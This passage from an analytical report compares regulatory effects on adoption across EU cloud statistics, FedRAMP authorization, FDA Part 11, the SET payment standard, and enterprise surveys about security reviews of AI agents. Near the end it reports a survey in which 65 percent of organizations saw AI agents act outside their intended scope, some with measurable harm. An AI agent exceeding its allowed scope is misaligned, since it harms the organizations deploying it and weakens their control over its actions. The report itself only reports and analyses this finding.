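| 2018 | 12 | EU 26% (older series, including the UK) | – |
| 2020 | 14 | EU 36% | US bank examiners' second statement (April) |
| 2021 | 15 | EU 42% | – |
| 2023 | 17 | EU 45.3% | – |
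| 2025 | 19 | EU 52.7% | EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies (January) |

All the EU figures come from Eurostat. EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026) gives the 2014 and 2025 figures, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026) gives the 2023 figure. The 2016, 2020 and 2021 figures appear in Greek City Times' *Greece nearly last in cloud computing usage; Cyprus fairs much better* and ECO News' *35% of Portuguese companies use cloud services* (2021). The 2018 figure is slightly too high to compare with the others because it includes the UK, where 42 percent of firms used the cloud. Including the UK raised the average by one point in 2014 and two in 2016, so a comparable figure for 2018 is probably about 24 percent.

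The American figure measures something different from the EU figure. In *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020) left out firms that had no IT function to move to the cloud. They also estimated answers for firms that skipped the question or ticked "don't know". Without those estimates, the share of firms using the cloud was 54.1 percent. The next year's edition of the same survey, which counted all firms, put it at 34 percent. These choices move the American figure by more than 40 percentage points, so comparing it with the EU figure gives only weak evidence about the effect of either side's rules.

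The guidance mostly explained how existing duties applied to cloud computing. In 2012, US bank examiners described it as another form of outsourcing, with the same basic risks. Their 2020 statement described good security practice without adding new expectations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, wrote in 2016 that it saw no fundamental reason why firms could not use the cloud within its rules. The US health department explained that a cloud provider storing patients' records falls under the health privacy law even if the records are encrypted and the provider has no key. The European Banking Authority (EBA) gave more detailed guidance, which covered banks' rights to audit their providers, where data is held and plans for leaving a provider.

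None of these texts required firms to obtain a permit before using cloud services, whereas US federal agencies require the services they use to be authorized. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the only law in the table, sets terms that banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology providers. It also places the most critical providers under EU oversight.

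The first guidance came 6 years after Amazon's launch for US banks, 10 years after it for UK financial firms and American health care, and 11 years after it for EU banks. The 14- and 19-year lags are for texts that followed earlier guidance. These lags don't measure how long firms waited, because firms could buy cloud services under the general rules in the meantime. By early 2018, a few months after the EBA published its recommendations, 56 percent of large EU enterprises outside finance were already paying for cloud services.

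### Adoption sped up among firms the guidance did not cover

EU cloud adoption rose about 0.6 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2016 and about 4 points a year from 2016 to 2020. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the speed *r* increased from about 0.04 to 0.22 a year. The FCA and the EBA published their guidance in 2016 and 2017, but the timing alone does not show that regulators released pent-up demand.

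The simplest version of that explanation cannot be right, because the guidance did not apply to the firms in this series. Eurostat's (2025) notes on the survey's methods show that it has not covered banks, insurers and other financial firms since 2014. The survey also leaves out health care. The acceleration took place among manufacturers, builders, shops, hotels and other firms outside those sectors.

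This comparison works like the false start dates that Miller and Tucker used to check their study of discovery rules. If adoption sped up this much without guidance, a similar acceleration at banks would not show that guidance caused it. Guidance for banks could have helped other firms indirectly, if cloud providers improved their contracts to satisfy banks and then offered the same terms to everyone. But better terms would probably have helped large companies with lawyers more than small ones, and the speed-up came from small and medium-sized firms.

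Large enterprises, which had worried most about security, kept adopting at the same speed. The share using cloud computing rose from 56 percent in 2018 to 85 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). That rise corresponds to an *r* of about 0.21 a year, the same as between 2014 and 2018. With figures for only 2014, 2018 and 2025, a pause and later catch-up could go unseen, but there is no sign of a lasting change in speed.

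The series is harder to interpret after 2020. Adoption rose by 6 points in the year to 2021, by less than 2 points a year from 2021 to 2023, and by 3.7 points a year from 2023 to 2025. The pandemic probably explains some of the jump in 2021, because companies needed their staff to work from home. Changes to the questionnaire may also explain some of it. In figures from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the share of firms using cloud security software is 0 in 2020 and 32 percent in 2021. That many Irish firms can't have started buying it in one year, so the earlier form probably did not list it. A longer list can raise reported adoption by reminding respondents of services their company already pays for.

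The pandemic can't explain the earlier acceleration. Eurostat usually runs the survey in the first half of the year, so the 2020 data were collected before the pandemic or in its first months. Adoption rose by 5 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2020, even if we start from the 26 percent figure for 2018, which is slightly too high.

Australia's figures show no such acceleration. The share of businesses paying for cloud services was 19 percent in the year to June 2014, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business Use of Information Technology, 2013-14* (2015). It was 31 percent two years later, according to the bureau's *Business Use of Information Technology* (2017). The bureau's *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2021) reports 42 percent for the year to June 2018 and 55 percent for the year to June 2020. The two-year gains were similar, at 12, 11 and 13 points,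 even though the last period included the first months of the pandemic.

These numbers cannot show the effect of DORA, because the 2025 survey took place within months of the law starting to apply and left out the financial firms that must comply.

### Did finance lag?

A proper test of the guidance would compare cloud use at banks and at similar firms outside finance, before and after the guidance was issued. The EU series doesn't allow this comparison, and adding financial firms to its average would not help much because there are so few of them. Researchers would need separate figures for finance over several years.

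The American survey groups finance with insurance and real estate, and covers only one year, 2017. The information sector had the highest cloud adoption that year, at about 89 percent of firms with any IT function, followed by professional services and education. The lowest rates were in agriculture, mining, utilities, retail, transportation and a mixed group that included restaurants and the arts. Zolas and colleagues list finance among neither the highest nor the lowest sectors, which suggests that it was in the middle. The survey year was five years after the bank examiners' first statement, so the figure can't show whether finance had started late and caught up.

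Financial firms seem to have been more worried than others. In the Australian survey for 2015–16, 22 percent of finance and insurance firms said the risk of a security breach limited or prevented their use of the cloud, compared with 11 percent in wholesale trade. Uncertainty about where their data would be was an obstacle for 16 percent of financial firms. Among Australian businesses as a whole, the most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge, at 18 percent, but only 13 percent of financial firms named it, so they seem to have understood the cloud relatively well. They also had some reason to worry. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, 22 percent of them reported internet security incidents, the highest share of any industry.

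Australia may be the best place to look for an effect of guidance on financial firms' cloud use, because its statistics cover those firms and break down the results by industry. A researcher could compare the figures for finance with those for another industry, such as professional services, around the dates of Australia's banking guidance. The comparison would still measure only whether firms use the cloud, but guidance for banks is mostly about what they put in it.

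The American health guidance raises the same difficulty. Zolas and colleagues list health care among the IT-intensive sectors they would expect to rely more on the cloud. Their figures are for 2017, the first full year after the guidance, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with because the survey had not asked about the cloud before.

### Depth of use grew later

Firms can start with email and move more sensitive work to the cloud years later. Each figure in the table below is the share of EU enterprises using the cloud multiplied by the share of those users that bought the given service. The figures for 2014 and 2018 come from Eurostat's older series, which includes the UK.

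| Share of all EU enterprises using the cloud for | 2014 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 13% | 18% | 45% |
| Office software | 6% | 14% | 38% |
| Finance or accounting software | 6% | 10% | 31% |
| The company's databases | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Computing power for the company's own software | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Accounting records are among a company's more sensitive data, and the share of firms keeping them in the cloud tripled between 2018 and 2025. Cloud database hosting spread more slowly. Among cloud users, the share that hosted a database there fell from 48 percent in 2018 to 45.5 percent in 2025, probably because many newcomers were small firms with simple needs. These figures include any firm that buys a service, so they don't show whether it moved one database or all of them.

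The rise in office software also suggests that cloud adoption grew partly for a reason that has little to do with regulation. Software companies switched from selling programs to renting them over the internet, so a firm could become a cloud user just by renewing its word-processing software.

A McKinsey survey of 90 organizations asked instead how much of their work ran on public clouds. Only 40 percent had more than a tenth of their workloads there, according to Cyber Security Hub's *Have Cyber Security Concerns Slowed Progress For Cloud Services?* (around January 2018), at a time when more than half of large EU enterprises counted as cloud users. Executives named security as one of the top barriers, along with the difficulty of managing the change and of making a business case. But 80 percent planned either to pass the 10 percent mark or to double their cloud use within three years, which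 suggests that they saw security as a reason to go slowly rather than to stay out.

The survey was small and covered several industries, so it doesn't show whether banks used the cloud less deeply than others. They probably did, because some financial institutions had policies that kept customers' personal data out of the cloud. None of these adoption statistics measures the size of that gap or whether it narrowed after regulators issued guidance.

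### Finland and Bulgaria

Cloud adoption varies widely within the EU, which is strong evidence that common rules are not the main influence on it. In 2025, 79.2 percent of Finnish enterprises paid for cloud services, compared with 17.8 percent of Bulgarian enterprises, although both countries had largely the same EU rules on privacy and outsourcing. Bulgaria's share in 2025 was the same as the EU average in 2014.

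The gap was already 57 percentage points in 2018, when Finland was at 65 percent and Bulgaria at 8. It was 62 points in 2021 and 61 in 2025. The EU's privacy law took effect and its financial rules grew stricter over those seven years, but the gap hardly changed.

The common rules can't have kept more than 20.8 percent of Finnish enterprises out of the cloud in 2025, because the other 79.2 percent were using it. If the rules kept out the same share in Bulgaria, adoption there would have been 38.6 percent without them, still less than half of Finland's actual rate. The true effect in Finland is probably much smaller than 20.8 points, because some firms have no use for the cloud or can't afford it.

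Common rules could still have affected Bulgaria more. A Bulgarian company with no lawyer or IT specialist may find a privacy rule harder to satisfy than a Finnish competitor does, and national authorities can apply the same rule differently. Comparing the two countries also can't reveal any effect that a rule had on both equally, and it doesn't measure the drop in depth of use that Demirer and colleagues attribute to the GDPR.

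Finnish adoption may be close to its ceiling. Statistics Finland's *Cloud services were used by 81 per cent of enterprises in 2022* reports a rise of 30 points in eight years, but Eurostat's figure three years later was slightly lower. Among large Finnish enterprises, 97 percent used the cloud, so nearly all the remaining non-users are smaller firms. Bulgaria is still early on its adoption curve. Its adoption grew at an *r* of about 0.13 a year between 2018 and 2025, a little faster than the EU average between 2014 and 2018. That looks more like a late start than a low ceiling, though it is too early to be sure.

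A lack of internet access does not explain the late start, since 98 percent of EU enterprises had access in 2021, and Greek City Times reports that the share was similarly high across member states. Slow connections may have mattered more. In Australia, 13 percent of businesses said unsuitable internet speed limited their use of information technology, and the same share cited a lack of skilled staff.

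Skills are a more promising explanation. IT specialists make up 8 percent of workers in Finland but only 3 percent in Greece and Romania, the two countries just above Bulgaria in cloud use. In Finland, 94 percent of small and medium-sized firms use at least 4 of 12 digital technologies, which Eurostat calls a basic level of digital intensity, compared with 38 percent in Bulgaria, the lowest share in the EU. This measure shows that Bulgarian firms are late in adopting most digital technologies, including ones with quite different rules, but it doesn't show why.

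Italy's cloud adoption rose from 23 percent in 2018, slightly below the EU average, to 75.6 percent in 2025, second only to Finland. Yet Italians rank near the bottom of the EU for shopping online and for using generative AI, so the public's digital habits are a poor guide to cloud adoption by firms. Between 2023 and 2025, adoption rose by 19.7 percentage points in Lithuania and fell by 1.6 points in Cyprus, although the fall may be sampling error.

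Firm size accounts for only part of the 61-point gap between countries. In 2025, 85 percent of large EU businesses bought cloud services, compared with 52 percent of small and medium-sized ones. At those rates, even a country with only large firms would be just 33 points ahead of a country with none.

Old computer systems may have held back some firms. Zolas and colleagues found that among American firms with fewer than ten employees, 74 percent of the youngest used the cloud, compared with 58 percent of the oldest. Use varied much less with age among firms with 10 to 249 employees, even though they would have had more old systems to replace. An old firm may have modern systems, so a firm's age is only a rough guide to the age of its systems.

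Fear of security problems also poorly explains the national differences. In 2024, 42 percent of Finnish businesses reported security incidents, the highest share in the EU, compared with 12 percent in Bulgaria, yet Finnish firms kept using the cloud. Firms that use more technology have more that can go wrong and may be better at noticing when it does.

### Why the order of events can mislead

Regulators often issue guidance on a technology after firms have started using it. The FCA had little reason to explain cloud outsourcing in 2007, when few of the firms it supervised could have been using the cloud. Cloud adoption that grew after such guidance might well have grown without it.

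Waiting can create the opposite illusion, that guidance sped up adoption. Suppose ten banks a year normally move to the cloud. When a regulator announces that guidance is coming, five of that year's ten wait and move the following year, along with the usual ten. Adoptions rise from 5 in the year before the guidance to 15 in the year after it. A simple comparison would suggest that guidance tripled the rate, when it only delayed five banks by a year.

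Firms can also respond before a rule applies. DORA entered into force in January 2023 but did not apply until January 2025, so banks had two years to renegotiate contracts or postpone projects. Any effect may therefore have begun well before the date in the table. Draft guidance may likewise affect firms before the regulator publishes the final version.

Banks' internal records would help distinguish between these possibilities. If reviewers had been turning down requests for cloud services because there was no guidance, the guidance probably mattered. If requests and approvals were both rising steadily before the regulator wrote anything, the regulator was probably following its banks.

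## Case histories of strict and loose requirements

The US government's own use of the cloud is better documented than banks' use. Federal agencies need an authorization before they use a cloud service, a stricter requirement than the guidance for banks. Official reports show how many services were authorized, roughly how long they waited, and how many agencies used services without authorization. Requirements were looser for drug makers' electronic records and online card payments.

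### FedRAMP, the US government's cloud authorization program

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services separately, and agencies could interpret the same federal rules differently. OMB wanted each service to go through one standard assessment that every agency could reuse. It gave agencies until June 2014 to use the program for all their cloud services, except private clouds inside federal buildings. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs FedRAMP.

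*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes two routes to FedRAMP authorization. On the more common one, a provider first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The provider then hires an independent firm to test its security controls and draws up a plan to fix any weaknesses the firm finds. The sponsoring agency reviews the documents, accepts the remaining risk and signs an "authority to operate". Finally, FedRAMP's own office checks the assessment and lists the service as authorized. On the other route, a board of chief information officers from three departments chose which services to review and took the sponsor's place. Any other agency that wants the service must still sign its own authorization, though it can reuse the documents.

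Eight providers gave GAO estimates of their authorization costs, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The range is wide partly because the providers counted different costs. One provider's $367,000 covered only what it paid the independent firm, while a small business's $3 million included its own staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Several providers had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them, for example by changing how they encrypted data.

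Agencies that sponsor a service also pay for it. Most agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs put its cost at about $380,000 for each of 27 services. Agencies that adopt the service later avoid much of this expense, so every agency has a reason to let another go first. Four providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find and that some agencies wanted to use their services but not sponsor them.

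By April 2023, FedRAMP listed 300 authorized services, or about 28 a year since it began operating in June 2012. The 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations to use these services, about five per service. Authorization took more than a year on average in 2024, according to a GSA estimate reported in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

### Agencies that went ahead anyway

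Unapproved use means that staff or departments use a technology without the review their organization requires. In the survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 agencies said they used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. One agency used 90 of these services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Agencies also reported 590 authorizations through FedRAMP, a figure that came from 23 of them, so roughly three in ten of the cloud uses they reported were outside the program. Of the 47 providers that responded, 31 said agencies had used services of theirs that lacked FedRAMP authorization.

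Some of these services had gone through a different review. One agency issued its own authorization because the provider's FedRAMP process was taking so long. Another considered its services private clouds, and therefore exempt, but checked them against FedRAMP's requirements anyway. Two agencies couldn't find an authorized provider that met their unusual needs. An official at another said providers did not want to pay for compliance unless enough federal customers were interested. An agency in that position might have had to go without a service permanently if it had followed the requirement.

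OMB made FedRAMP compulsory but did not collect data on agencies' use of cloud services the program had not authorized, or hold agencies accountable for using them. According to GAO, nine agencies told OMB in late 2022 that they used such services. One was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The Treasury and Veterans Affairs were not among the nine, yet both told GAO's auditors that they had used unauthorized services. They may have stopped by late 2022, or the official count may be too low.

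The 24 agencies' authorizations also grew, from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, or about 51 percent a year. Growth then slowed to about 13 percent a year until April 2023. The slowdown might reflect a bottleneck at FedRAMP, or agencies might already have had most of the services they wanted. The figures also depend on agencies sending FedRAMP a copy of each authorization letter, which three of the four agencies GAO examined in 2019 did not do consistently.

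The history of one Microsoft product shows how agencies can weaken an approval body by using a product it has not yet approved. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) traces the review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. FedRAMP, the approval body, had a small staff that could not keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP began its review that April.

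The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours over three years, never received the detail they wanted, and broke off the talks in October 2023. Microsoft replied that no standard for such diagrams existed and that it had provided the information in other ways. Meanwhile, other agencies and defense contractors had adopted GCC High, partly because the Justice Department's approval reassured them. In late 2024 the reviewers reported that they lacked confidence in their assessment of its security, but FedRAMP authorized it anyway. By then a refusal would have hurt the agencies that depended on it, so FedRAMP was much less free to refuse than it would have been in 2020.

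### The redesign of FedRAMP in 2025 and 2026

GSA announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It relies less on written descriptions of a provider's security and more on measurable results, and a provider can apply without a sponsor. In August, GSA estimated that authorization now took about five weeks. Authorizations rose from 49 in fiscal year 2024 (MeriTalk, 2025) to 144 in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September (FedRAMP, *Timeline*).

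Nearly all of this increase came through the old process. FedRAMP (2025) reported 118 authorizations by late July, and only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, according to GSA (2025). Providers had submitted 69 packages through the old process since the fiscal year began, so about 45 of the authorized services had presumably been waiting since before then. FedRAMP had cleared 49 services in the previous year, and at that pace a new service behind those 45 would have waited about 11 months. The queue alone could therefore explain most of the delay in 2024. FedRAMP eliminated the backlog by September 2025, which should have shortened the wait sharply even if nobody had redesigned the assessment.

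The redesigned process took longer to put in place. A first pilot, for low-risk services, received 26 submissions and initially produced 12 authorizations. A government shutdown delayed the start of a second pilot, for moderate-risk services. According to FedRAMP (2026), it opened on November 18, 2025, and the first services received authorization on March 6, 2026, more than 15 weeks later. That period includes the time for applications, so it isn't directly comparable with GSA's five weeks.

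FedRAMP published the full 20x rules in June 2026 and now calls its authorizations "certifications". By early November, seven products had full 20x certification in Class A, the new entry level, and one had it in Class C, which roughly matches the old moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Another 26 had pilot certifications, and nearly 100 had begun the process. More than 19 months after announcing the redesign, the program had certified only eight products under its full new rules.

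In August 2025 FedRAMP published criteria for giving some AI services priority, and on September 2 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list. ChatGPT later received a pilot certification in Class C. The first approvals at that level came in March 2026, so ChatGPT waited at least six months even with priority. Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot certification in Class B, the old low level. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification, and the Department of Agriculture and GSA can now use its product. Some Anthropic products were still going through the process in November.

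These cases provide little evidence of how long an ordinary service would wait, because the second pilot accepted only prioritized AI services, participants that had passed the first pilot, and a few kinds of tool that FedRAMP considered critical. If the program's capacity is fixed, moving AI services to the front lengthens the wait for other services.

Removing the need for a sponsor seems to have mattered. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the change allowed several kinds of service to take part, and the largest group of submissions came from makers of risk and compliance management software. The recap also reports that no participant was interested in reusing an existing assessment such as a SOC 2 report. Companies with a SOC 2 report can't count on it to save them much work on a government authorization.

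FedRAMP's history is good evidence that an overloaded approver can delay services for a year, and that the wait falls quickly when the approver catches up. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because there is no similar government without such a program for comparison, and OMB was pushing agencies toward the cloud throughout. FedRAMP believes that agencies already use the pilot products widely but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this. The clearest harm was probably a narrower choice of services, especially from small providers that couldn't find a sponsor or spend a million dollars before their first federal sale.

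### Electronic records in drug manufacturing

A drug manufacturer has to keep records of how it makes each batch, including who weighed the ingredients and who approved the result. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule, 21 CFR Part 11, that set conditions for using electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. A company had to validate its computer systems, which means testing them and documenting that they work as intended. The systems also had to keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who created or changed each record and when.

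Manufacturers could install these systems without advance approval from the FDA, and an inspector might examine one months or years later. According to its September 2003 notice in the Federal Register, the agency had meant the rule to permit the widest possible use of electronic technology consistent with protecting public health. Without a rule, manufacturers might have hesitated to give up paper because they couldn't be sure inspectors would accept the alternative.

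After the rule took effect, companies spent years working out what it required. They assessed their systems, listed the gaps, and planned replacements for those that fell short, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2003). Compliance could be expensive. Suppose a laboratory had an instrument from 1990 that saved its results to a file but didn't log changes. It might have to replace the instrument, even though it still worked, to get an audit trail.

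According to the FDA's 2003 guidance, critics argued that some interpretations of the rule restricted electronic technology unnecessarily, cost far more than anyone had expected when the FDA drafted the rule, and discouraged innovation without much benefit to public health. The disputes were mostly about validation, audit trails, keeping and copying records, and old systems, according to an earlier notice in the Federal Register (February 2003).

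In February 2003 the FDA withdrew its earlier guidance and published a new draft, which it finalized that September. The new guidance applied the rule to fewer records, mainly those that other FDA rules already required. The agency also said that in most cases it did not intend to enforce several of the disputed requirements, and it largely spared systems in use before the rule took effect. Manufacturers still had to keep accurate records under the other rules. Many in the industry welcomed the change, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion* (2003). The regulation itself stayed the same, although the FDA expected to amend it, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA plans to amend 21 CFR Part 11 rules* (2003) reported.

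The FDA's decision to relax the rule suggests that the complaints had some substance, since it had little reason to do so if the rule caused no trouble. But companies complain about most rules that cost them money, and the complaints don't show how many manufacturers kept using paper because of this one. Many of the disputes were about systems that companies already had. As in the cloud surveys, the companies with the most to complain about may have been the ones that had adopted the most technology.

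The lenient treatment of old systems could also have slowed the adoption of new ones, because a manufacturer that kept its 1996 system avoided some requirements that would apply to a replacement. Companies like exemptions for technology they already own, but these exemptions make upgrading relatively more expensive.

### Card payments online

In the mid-1990s, banks and card companies worried that criminals would steal card numbers on the internet. Visa and Microsoft began developing one system for secure payments, while MasterCard and IBM supported another. In 1995 the two groups began working together to produce Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce*. SET required both shoppers and merchants to have digital certificates, which are electronic documents that prove identity. It let merchants take orders without seeing the card number.

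The simpler alternative was Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts the connection between a shopper's browser and a website. Shoppers didn't have to register for anything. But SSL did not prove that a shopper owned the card, and it gave the merchant the card number, which a thief could later steal from the merchant's computers. SET offered shoppers more privacy and suited three-way transactions between shopper, merchant and payment processor better, according to Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!*

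Merchants could accept cards online without SET, and most did. Datamation reported that SSL was already widely used when Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, was planning its second SET trial, with a thousand customers and at most a dozen merchants. David's *Get ready, SET, wait* reported that three of Australia's four largest banks wanted to see more consumer demand before they supported SET, while merchants said that mass demand would not come until the banks supported it.

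SET was hard to spread because a payment worked only if both the shopper and the merchant had it. If a fifth of shoppers and a fifth of merchants had adopted it independently, it would have worked for only 4 percent of purchases. SSL needed only the merchant to act, since popular browsers already included it. According to TechTarget's *Secure Electronic Transaction SET*, SET was also complex enough to slow down transactions, and products from different suppliers did not always work together.

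Merchants had reason to want better security, as one supporter of SET told American Banker that some were reporting losses of 10 to 50 percent of their online sales. But retailers were among SET's most troublesome critics, probably in part because shoppers who have to install software and register may give up and leave. American shoppers had less reason to make the effort because federal law limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. That guarantee reassured buyers, as Akerlof's argument would predict, and applied regardless of the payment technology used.

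Support for SET faded, and the card companies turned to other standards. In 2004 they agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers how businesses protect the card data they hold. Merchants' contracts with banks required them to follow it, and many small merchants could assess their own compliance with a questionnaire. By then online sales had been growing for about a decade. Unlike SET, which merchants could ignore in 1997, PCI DSS was hard to refuse for a shop that depended on card payments.

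The failure of SET shows that people will buy online in large numbers without the strongest available security, but not what would have happened if the card companies had required SET for every online payment. Online sales would probably have grown more slowly at first, because neither shoppers nor merchants were ready to use it. Better protection might also have prevented some fraud, but the experience of merchants who chose SSL can't show how much.

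### Does a single, compulsory approver slow adoption most?

One hypothesis is that requirements slow adoption most when nobody can use a technology until a single body approves it, because a queue for approval then delays every user.

| Requirement | Could users go ahead without approval? | Who approved? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP before 2025 | Not officially, but many agencies did | A sponsoring agency or a board, then FedRAMP's office | Waits of more than a year in 2024, while federal cloud use grew |
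| Part 11, 1997–2003 | Yes, at the risk of failing an inspection | Nobody in advance | High costs and complaints, with an unknown effect on adoption |
| SET | Yes, by using SSL | Certificate issuers, usually through banks | SET failed and online sales grew |

SET and FedRAMP fit the hypothesis only loosely. Merchants who could avoid SET's demands did so, and online payments spread. Under FedRAMP, federal agencies faced something close to a single approver, and the waits were long. But enough agencies bypassed FedRAMP that its history can't show what happens when unapproved use is impossible. Medical devices in the United States come closer to that case, because a company can't sell most new kinds of device until the FDA clears or approves them. Stern found that the first device of each new kind faced an extra delay of several months.

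FedRAMP's wait also fell from more than a year to about five weeks while it remained the central approver, so the wait under a single approver can be long or short. A central approver can also save time when agencies reuse its approvals. In GAO's 2019 audit, 21 of 23 agencies said that reusing the board's authorizations reduced their time and effort. If each agency had needed its own full review, the first to adopt a service might have started using it sooner, but later ones would probably have waited longer.

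The best evidence against the hypothesis is Miller and Tucker's study of hospitals. It found that rules on electronic discovery reduced the yearly adoption rate of electronic records by a third, even though no hospital needed permission to install them. Part 11 may be a similar case, if the complaints about it were right. Fear of a lawsuit or an inspection continues after a company installs a system, whereas the wait for approval ends once the company obtains it.

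The risk of lawsuits could reduce adoption more than a long wait for approval. In the earlier ten-year example, the discovery rules cut hospitals' adoption from 29 to 20 percent. A compulsory approval that delayed every hospital by one year would cut it only to 26 percent.

For a technology that spreads quickly, the answer depends on when adoption is measured. On the earlier example curve, which reaches 50 percent after two years, a one-year delay lowers year 2 adoption to 23 percent, while a one-third cut in speed lowers it to 31 percent. By year 4, adoption is higher with the delay, at 77 percent, than with the slower growth, at 69 percent. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a forecast of the next year or two than for a forecast of the next decade.

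## What surveys, interviews and usage data show about agents in companies

Unlike federal agencies that want to use cloud services, most companies don't need an outside body's permission to use an AI agent. One of their own executives usually decides, and few companies publish those decisions. Much of the evidence on delays therefore comes from surveys, and companies that sell AI or security products paid for many of them.

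### Delays and reduced permissions

The most detailed figures come from *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026), which reports an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research and consulting firm. Protegrity, which sells data-protection software, sponsored the paper. In the survey, 83 percent agreed that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects from going into production, and the 126 respondents who had seen delays also said how long the delays lasted.

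| Length of delay | Share of organizations with delays |
|---|---|
| Days | 5% |
| Weeks | 29% |
| 1 to 3 months | 37% |
| 4 to 6 months | 22% |
| 7 to 12 months | 5% |
| More than 12 months | 2% |

Two-thirds of these organizations had waited a month or longer. The average delay is just under three months if we use the midpoint of each range and 15 months for the longest range, or a little over two months if we also count organizations without delays as zero. This estimate is rough because the question covered all AI projects, not just agents, and a respondent with one badly delayed project may have had that one in mind. Some of the delay might also have occurred without the review, if integration work was running late at the same time.

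Only two of the 152 organizations surveyed had paused their AI work over risk or compliance, and 88 percent planned to raise their budgets for agents by at least 10 percent. But the question about the stage of their work had no answer for organizations without an AI project, so the survey can't show how many companies never started one because they expected a difficult review.

Reviews also changed what the organizations deployed. Forty-three percent of respondents said security concerns frequently led them to deploy agents in a "diminished" state on high-value projects, and 39 percent said this happened occasionally. The manufacturer's invoice agent would count as diminished if it could prepare payments but not release them. Choosing "occasionally" also meant agreeing that the organization usually found manual workarounds, so the 43 percent is a better guide to how many organizations face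 lasting limits than the combined 82 percent.

In another survey, which used a different sample and was commissioned by the security vendor Cequence, EMA found that 65 percent of organizations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. According to TechInformed, the 202 respondents made IT or security decisions at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, all of which were already deploying agents or considering them. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29 percent of respondents had suffered a measurable impact and 36 percent had caught the problem before it did material harm.

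Such percentages can vary considerably between surveys. In the Cequence survey, 68 percent said a review had delayed or stopped a deployment, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). This is 15 points below the Protegrity figure, even though the Cequence question also covered stopped deployments. In the Protegrity survey, 47 percent said the chief information security officer approves AI deployments, compared with 16 percent in the Cequence survey. The same research firm ran both surveys in the same year, so differences in samples and wording probably explain much of the gaps.

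### Polls with other sponsors

Apono, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, polled 250 senior cybersecurity professionals at organizations with at least 250 employees in December 2025, according to SecurityBrief US. Its chief executive said that security leaders were "actively slowing" the adoption of agents. In the poll, 21 percent of respondents said security and data concerns had caused significant delays or reduced the scope of their projects. Another 77 percent reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, which could mean as little as one extra meeting. 24x7 Magazine's report that these concerns had affected the projects of 98 percent of respondents includes both groups.

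Companies that sell agents have the opposite interest. CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents, surveyed 500 senior executives. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 65 percent said their organizations were already using agents, and all 500 planned to expand their use during the year. Even so, they named security among their top concerns, along with integration and reliability.

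Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries, in August and September 2025. Only 21 percent said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on such governance. The figure measures preparation rather than delay, since a company with immature governance might hold its agents back or deploy them with little review. In the same survey, 23 percent of companies used agents at least moderately and 74 percent expected to within two years, so many apparently didn't see their lack of preparation as a reason to stop.

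McKinsey, another consulting firm, surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. In its *State of AI trust in 2026*, nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. This suggests that respondents worried more about what agents might do than about regulation. As in the cloud surveys, the answers don't separate the effect of these worries from the effect of a formal review. Respondents whose job is to manage risk may also be especially likely to name it as a barrier.

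About 8 percent of the organizations in the McKinsey survey reported AI-related incidents, far fewer than the 65 percent in EMA's survey that had seen an agent exceed its scope. Many companies probably wouldn't call it an incident if an agent opened a folder it didn't need and someone noticed.

### What people who build agents report

Developers see different problems than security leaders do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025 and a survey of 306 people who build agents. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilots. When these developers ranked their priorities, 38 percent put technical performance first, which includes reliability. Compliance came first for 17 percent and governance for 3 percent.

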